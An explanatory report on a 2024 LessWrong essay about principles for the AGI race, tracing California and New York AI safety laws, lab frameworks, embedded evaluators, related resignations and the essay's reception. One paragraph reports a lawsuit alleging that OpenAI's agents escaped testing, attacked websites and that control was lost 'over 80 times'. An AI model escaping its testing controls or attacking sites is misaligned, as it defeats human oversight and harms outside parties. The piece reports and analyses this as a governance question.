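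There has also been some progress on principle 6. OpenAI has proposed that all labs adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI also says it will argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Saunders found no attempt of this kind in 2023. However, OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold should be or what a lab must do to pass it.

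### SB 1047 and the Frontier Model Division

When Saunders wrote the essay, he knew of no law that would hinder a company from releasing a Critical system. He thought SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was the best attempt so far to provide a check.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Saunders cared most that the state would learn how companies assessed their risks, and that employees who reported a danger would have legal protection even if nobody had yet broken a law or come to harm. Companies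 would still have made the decisions, but outsiders would have known about them and could have stepped in if a decision was clearly unreasonable.

Early versions of the bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division. It would only have advised California's attorney general, with no power to fine anyone or enforce the law. Saunders hoped it would recruit people who understood the technology and could represent the public when companies faced high-risk decisions.

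Anthropic asked legislators to remove the division. In a letter Saunders quotes, the company's state and local policy lead objected that the division's mandate was too vague and that, "depending on its opinions or political agenda", it might harm startups and independent developers as well as large labs. Anthropic also wanted the state to rely on liability after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. It thought this would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

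Saunders thought the first request went against principle 1, because Anthropic was discouraging a government from building the expertise it needed to take part in these decisions. He admitted he was no expert on government agencies and that the division might have worked badly. But he would have expected a responsible company to suggest a better design, or at least to ask only for lower fines.

He argued that the second request contradicted principle 2. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a person who is sure nothing will go wrong. Other people would be in danger too. A badly run agency is a real possibility, but this is the stronger of his two complaints because liability is least effective against the mistakes he fears most.

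Legislators removed the division but kept a smaller board inside an existing agency. They also kept some protection for whistleblowers and the state's power to act before harm occurs if there is an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". Anthropic then reviewed the bill again and concluded that it "presents a feasible compliance burden", which Saunders took as a sign of good faith.

He judged OpenAI much more harshly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should regulate such risks instead. Saunders called this fearmongering. OpenAI had not named a specific harmful provision or suggested an improvement, and Congress was not working on anything similar. He argued that if OpenAI sincerely preferred a federal law, it could have proposed months earlier an amendment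 ending the California law once a similar federal one existed.

### The laws that followed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it chose which models to cover by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Anthropic had endorsed.

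Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary by TensorFeed. SB 53 therefore includes the two provisions Saunders considered most important, but it omits the duty of reasonable care, so it does more for principle 1 than for principle 2.

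OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian law and a European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains in place for OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The public still depends on OpenAI's willingness to keep its word on those practices.

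New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators had passed prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have directly addressed Saunders's complaint. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. But the act still sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports, which is close to what Saunders wanted from the Frontier Model Division. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it's too early to know how well the office will work.

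California may already need such a body. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, the attorney general's office, which the Frontier Model Division would have advised, is struggling to find out what happened months after the harm.

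Both companies now ask for more government involvement than they did in 2024. OpenAI supports stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This power resembles the emergency power that survived in SB 1047 and would go further than SB 53. But evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Saunders did not object to a federal law replacing California's if the new law was similar enough.

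### Anthropic's policy and the outside assessors

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company originally promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing would achieve little if competitors carried on. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

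Saunders had also suggested a large lead as a condition for slowing down, so the new policy partly follows principle 3. But it gives Anthropic no reason to stop when it is behind or level with a rival, however dangerous its models are. If every lab adopted the same policy and the race stayed close, none of them would have to stop.

Anthropic has gone further in giving outside evaluators access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR, the nonprofit Saunders joined after OpenAI, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work with them, can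 redact confidential information and can ask for delays.

These arrangements come close to the minimum in principle 1, which is to involve people without a conflict of interest. They also suit the critics who wanted a few trusted people to look closely for everyone else. But the assessors have no power over a release. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside banks, but a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change.

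Even narrow redactions can matter a good deal. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Saunders might well accept that reason, since he worried about rivals catching up by copying. But the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for one of the most important facts about the race.

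## How does the post compare with other departure statements of 2024, and how did readers judge it?

Saunders was one of several people who left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly explained why. Most of them thought the company was unprepared for what it was trying to build, but they wanted different things done about it.

Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment team's two leaders, gave his reasons in a thread on X on 17 May 2024. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for quite some time. His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. He ended by asking his former colleagues to act with the seriousness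 their work deserved. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month, the kind of move Saunders later ruled out for himself.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned from OpenAI in April. He wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, which is close to Saunders's explanation. Both men were predicting how OpenAI would act in a situation it had not yet reached, so neither could point to a disaster as proof. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, though he expected at the time that this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

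In June, Kokotajlo and Saunders signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI. Saunders confirmed that he had signed the letter and reprinted it in the testimony he submitted to the US Senate that September, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

The signatories argued that AI companies hold a lot of unpublished information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and no law yet covers many of the dangers that worried the signatories. They asked companies to promise four things:

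- not to ban or punish criticism about risk, for instance by interfering with vested equity
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

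The last promise is the hardest for a company to make because it means tolerating some leaks. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists.

These voluntary promises would make it easier for staff to object without resigning first. But the signatories also wrote that nobody could count on all the companies to share information voluntarily, and by September Saunders was asking for laws.

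Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October on much better terms, and still thought OpenAI was a good place for many people to work. In an essay announcing his departure, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this. He wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about a company when you work with its people every day. Saunders had the same worry when he asked for decision-makers without a conflict of interest. Brundage also warned that treating AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies makes people more likely to cut corners on safety.

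Saunders also explains his departure and asks for reforms, but most of his essay sets out principles for the people still making the decisions. He asks lab staff to work out how they would handle a high-risk decision, even if they reject his principles and disagree with what he did. Otherwise, he warns, they will be "shepherded along" until it is too late to act. One LessWrong reader especially liked the approach of telling people who are going to do something risky what they should at least do first, and thought it would work well for other issues.

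The principles don't entirely suit that audience, though. An ordinary researcher can set conditions for resigning, refuse to help an unaccountable boss and notice warning signs, but can't commission an independent review of a model or negotiate with China. Most of the principles are therefore more useful to researchers for judging an employer than for deciding what to do themselves. Saunders used them this way himself. He wrote them out before he read Anthropic's position on SB 1047, and was glad he had, because it helped him see clearly where the two conflicted.

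### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked on the Superalignment team, drew nearly the opposite lesson. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, an accusation he disputed. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that is more a forecast than a departure statement.

*Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would accelerate every field of science and technology, giving their owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that China is still competitive and, if it built them first, might be able to establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. He concluded that the United States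 had to win the race.

Aschenbrenner and Saunders both thought AGI might be only a few years away, and both wanted much better security. Aschenbrenner argued that American safety work would hardly matter if someone else could steal the finished model. But he thought aligning superhuman systems, though difficult, was probably doable with enough resources, while Saunders thought nobody knew how to do it. Losing the race would be the main danger if Aschenbrenner is right, but Saunders's view implies that even the winner may be unable to control what it has built.

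Saunders and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about how much anyone knew about China. Saunders's fourth principle rules out racing on the basis of rough estimates of what China could build. He doesn't name Aschenbrenner, but *Situational Awareness* relies partly on such estimates.

Saunders was blunter in a comment he posted as William_S on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that people who don't understand the Chinese situation should avoid moves that could escalate a race, such as "loud and confident predictions that a race is the only way". Such predictions can help cause a race, because if influential Americans announce that their country must reach superintelligence first, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up. The Americans can then cite the speed-up as proof that they were right.

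In another comment, apparently replying to criticism of the first, Saunders admitted he was "grumpy about Leopold's position" and said he had not aimed at the real problems or given a good general rule. He was right to back down, because a rule against alarming predictions would also stop someone who had correctly predicted a race from saying so, and Saunders was making alarming predictions himself. The fourth principle is a better answer to Aschenbrenner because it lets anyone argue for racing as long as they have checked the facts.

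Aschenbrenner's side of the argument still caught on. *Against racing to AGI*, a later paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, says in its introduction that the opposing view had become "unfortunately common".

### The podcast and the Senate testimony

Saunders used another historical comparison before he settled on the Manhattan Project. In July 2024, he said on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast that he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo program or the Titanic. He said NASA assessed the dangers of going to the Moon carefully and had enough redundancy to bring the Apollo 13 crew home when things went badly wrong. The Titanic's owners, in his account, were competing with another line to build bigger ships. They put a lot of work into watertight compartments so that they could call the ship unsinkable, but didn't provide enough lifeboats for everyone.

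The Apollo comparison works better as an argument for preparing to be wrong, which Saunders turned into the margin for error in principle 2. It can't show that racing is always reckless, since Apollo was also a race, against the Soviet Union, and a fire during a 1967 test killed three astronauts. The Manhattan Project suits the rest of his argument better, because the bomb endangered people who had never heard of it and the scientists had to decide whether to keep working after Germany was defeated.

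Saunders testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September, eighteen days after publishing the essay. He told the senators it was plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's new system, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. He had spent years training for the same competition in high school and had not done as well.

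That somewhat overstated o1's result. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version with extra training in programming reached the gold-medal score when allowed 10,000 attempts per problem. With the 50 attempts that human contestants get, it finished around the middle of the field.

Saunders said that, for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This was his most striking claim about OpenAI, but it doesn't appear in the essay. It was a first-hand account, and much more specific than his earlier complaints about the leadership's good faith.

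He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting releases ahead of rigorous testing, and saw a real risk that it would miss a dangerous ability in a future model. His example was o1's ability to help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Testers had found this ability, and Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the testing methods, so the example shows why testing matters but not that OpenAI tested badly.

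Saunders supported Leike's account of the Superalignment team, saying that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The two had worked together, so this isn't independent confirmation. Saunders added that the team had to work out how to control smarter systems as it went along, "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible".

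He asked Congress for several things:

- a clear point of contact in government for insiders, with legal protection for those who use it
- compulsory testing by third parties, before and after a company releases a model, with the results shared
- an independent oversight organisation and compulsory transparency, as in a framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee.

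Much of this would turn the principles into law. He closely repeated principle 1 when he said that the public and scientists must help decide how to handle any technology that puts everyone at significant risk. Outside testing would provide the independent review that principle 2 calls for, and an oversight body would make it harder to hold power without answering to anyone, as principle 7 requires.

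Saunders's opening statement to the senators almost entirely omits the four principles about racing. He mentioned foreign adversaries only as possible thieves, which is a reason for better security, not for going faster. He didn't ask the senators to try negotiating with China, find out how close it was or let in more of its researchers. This is surprising, because only governments can do most of those things. A short statement at a hearing about AI companies' insiders may not have had room for these requests, though he was unlikely to get a better audience for them.

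### Votes and comments

The essay was popular on LessWrong. In May 2025 it had 248 points, the fourth-highest score among posts from August 2024, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes from users with a stronger record on the site count for more.

The post had only 17 comments. Raemon, who doubted principle 1, was sad that there wasn't more discussion and suggested that people who agreed might have had nothing to add, while those who disagreed weren't interested in engaging. Working through the principles properly might also feel too much like work. Raemon's other suggestion was that raising enough money to run a leading lab may select for people who wouldn't aspire to such rules.

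Other posts give some idea of how unusual the lack of comments was. GreaterWrong listed a short news post about Sutskever's and Leike's resignations with 246 points and 95 comments. Max Tegmark's post attacking the idea that democracies should race to AGI together had 224 points and 60 comments. But a post arguing that AI companies weren't really using external evaluators had 242 points and just 15 comments, so many readers evidently approved of posts about AI governance without wanting to discuss them.

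Raemon's first explanation also fits what the commenters argued about. They challenged the principles and persuaded Saunders to give up his tenfold margin, but they barely disputed his criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic. He got useful corrections from people who broadly shared his fears, but no defence from the people he was accusing.

The response on the Effective Altruism Forum was friendlier and quieter, with 81 points and four comments, one of them an automatic summary. One reader called the essay "interesting & forceful" and was very happy to see it in public. Another liked the method of looking for principles that would have worked in many situations, but wanted more cases than the Manhattan Project. That criticism is fair, because rules drawn from one episode may fit it too closely, and Saunders chose one in which the feared rival turned out to be far behind.

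### The LessWrong Review

LessWrong users also judge posts in retrospect each winter, looking back at those from the previous calendar year. They began considering the posts of 2024 at the end of 2025. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, a member of the site's team explains that most arguments on LessWrong are hard to test by experiment, so people need another way to check whether the posts that once excited them still make sense.

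The Review has three phases. Users first nominate posts by voting for those they consider important. Each user has 500 points to allocate, and stronger votes use disproportionately more: a vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a user could give the strongest vote to only eleven posts. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, when users review them. Those with at least one review reach the final vote, where voters have to at least skim the reviews. The team treats the result as a strong guide to which posts to honour, but keeps some editorial discretion.

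LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Of the nominated posts, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. LessWrong honoured the top 50, about 1% of the year's posts. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

The process measures lasting enthusiasm better than it measures truth. One user pointed out that anyone who reviews an unreviewed post to criticise it helps it reach the final vote, which discourages criticism. The organisers also worried about the quality of the reviews, so they extended the discussion phase and asked for more thorough and critical reviews, as they explained in *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*.

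Saunders's essay is not among the 49 honoured posts that LessWrong summarises on its page for 2024, but it is unclear whether anyone nominated or reviewed it, or where it ranked. The honoured posts include one on a related subject, Adam Scholl's proposal that AI companies pay the people who evaluate risks in cash instead of equity, so that they don't lose money by raising the alarm. Scholl's post had fewer points than Saunders's essay in May 2025. It takes about a minute to read, compared with eighteen for Saunders's, and makes a single suggestion that a company could adopt immediately.

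Later votes suggest that interest in Saunders's essay faded. In May 2025 it had 248 points, the same as a post about truth-seeking in the effective altruism movement. In April 2026 the list of posts by William_S still showed "Principles for the AGI Race" with 248 points and 17 comments. By June 2026 the other post had 278 points and two reviews, according to GreaterWrong, and LessWrong had honoured it. Reviews bring old posts back to the site's front page, where they can collect new votes.
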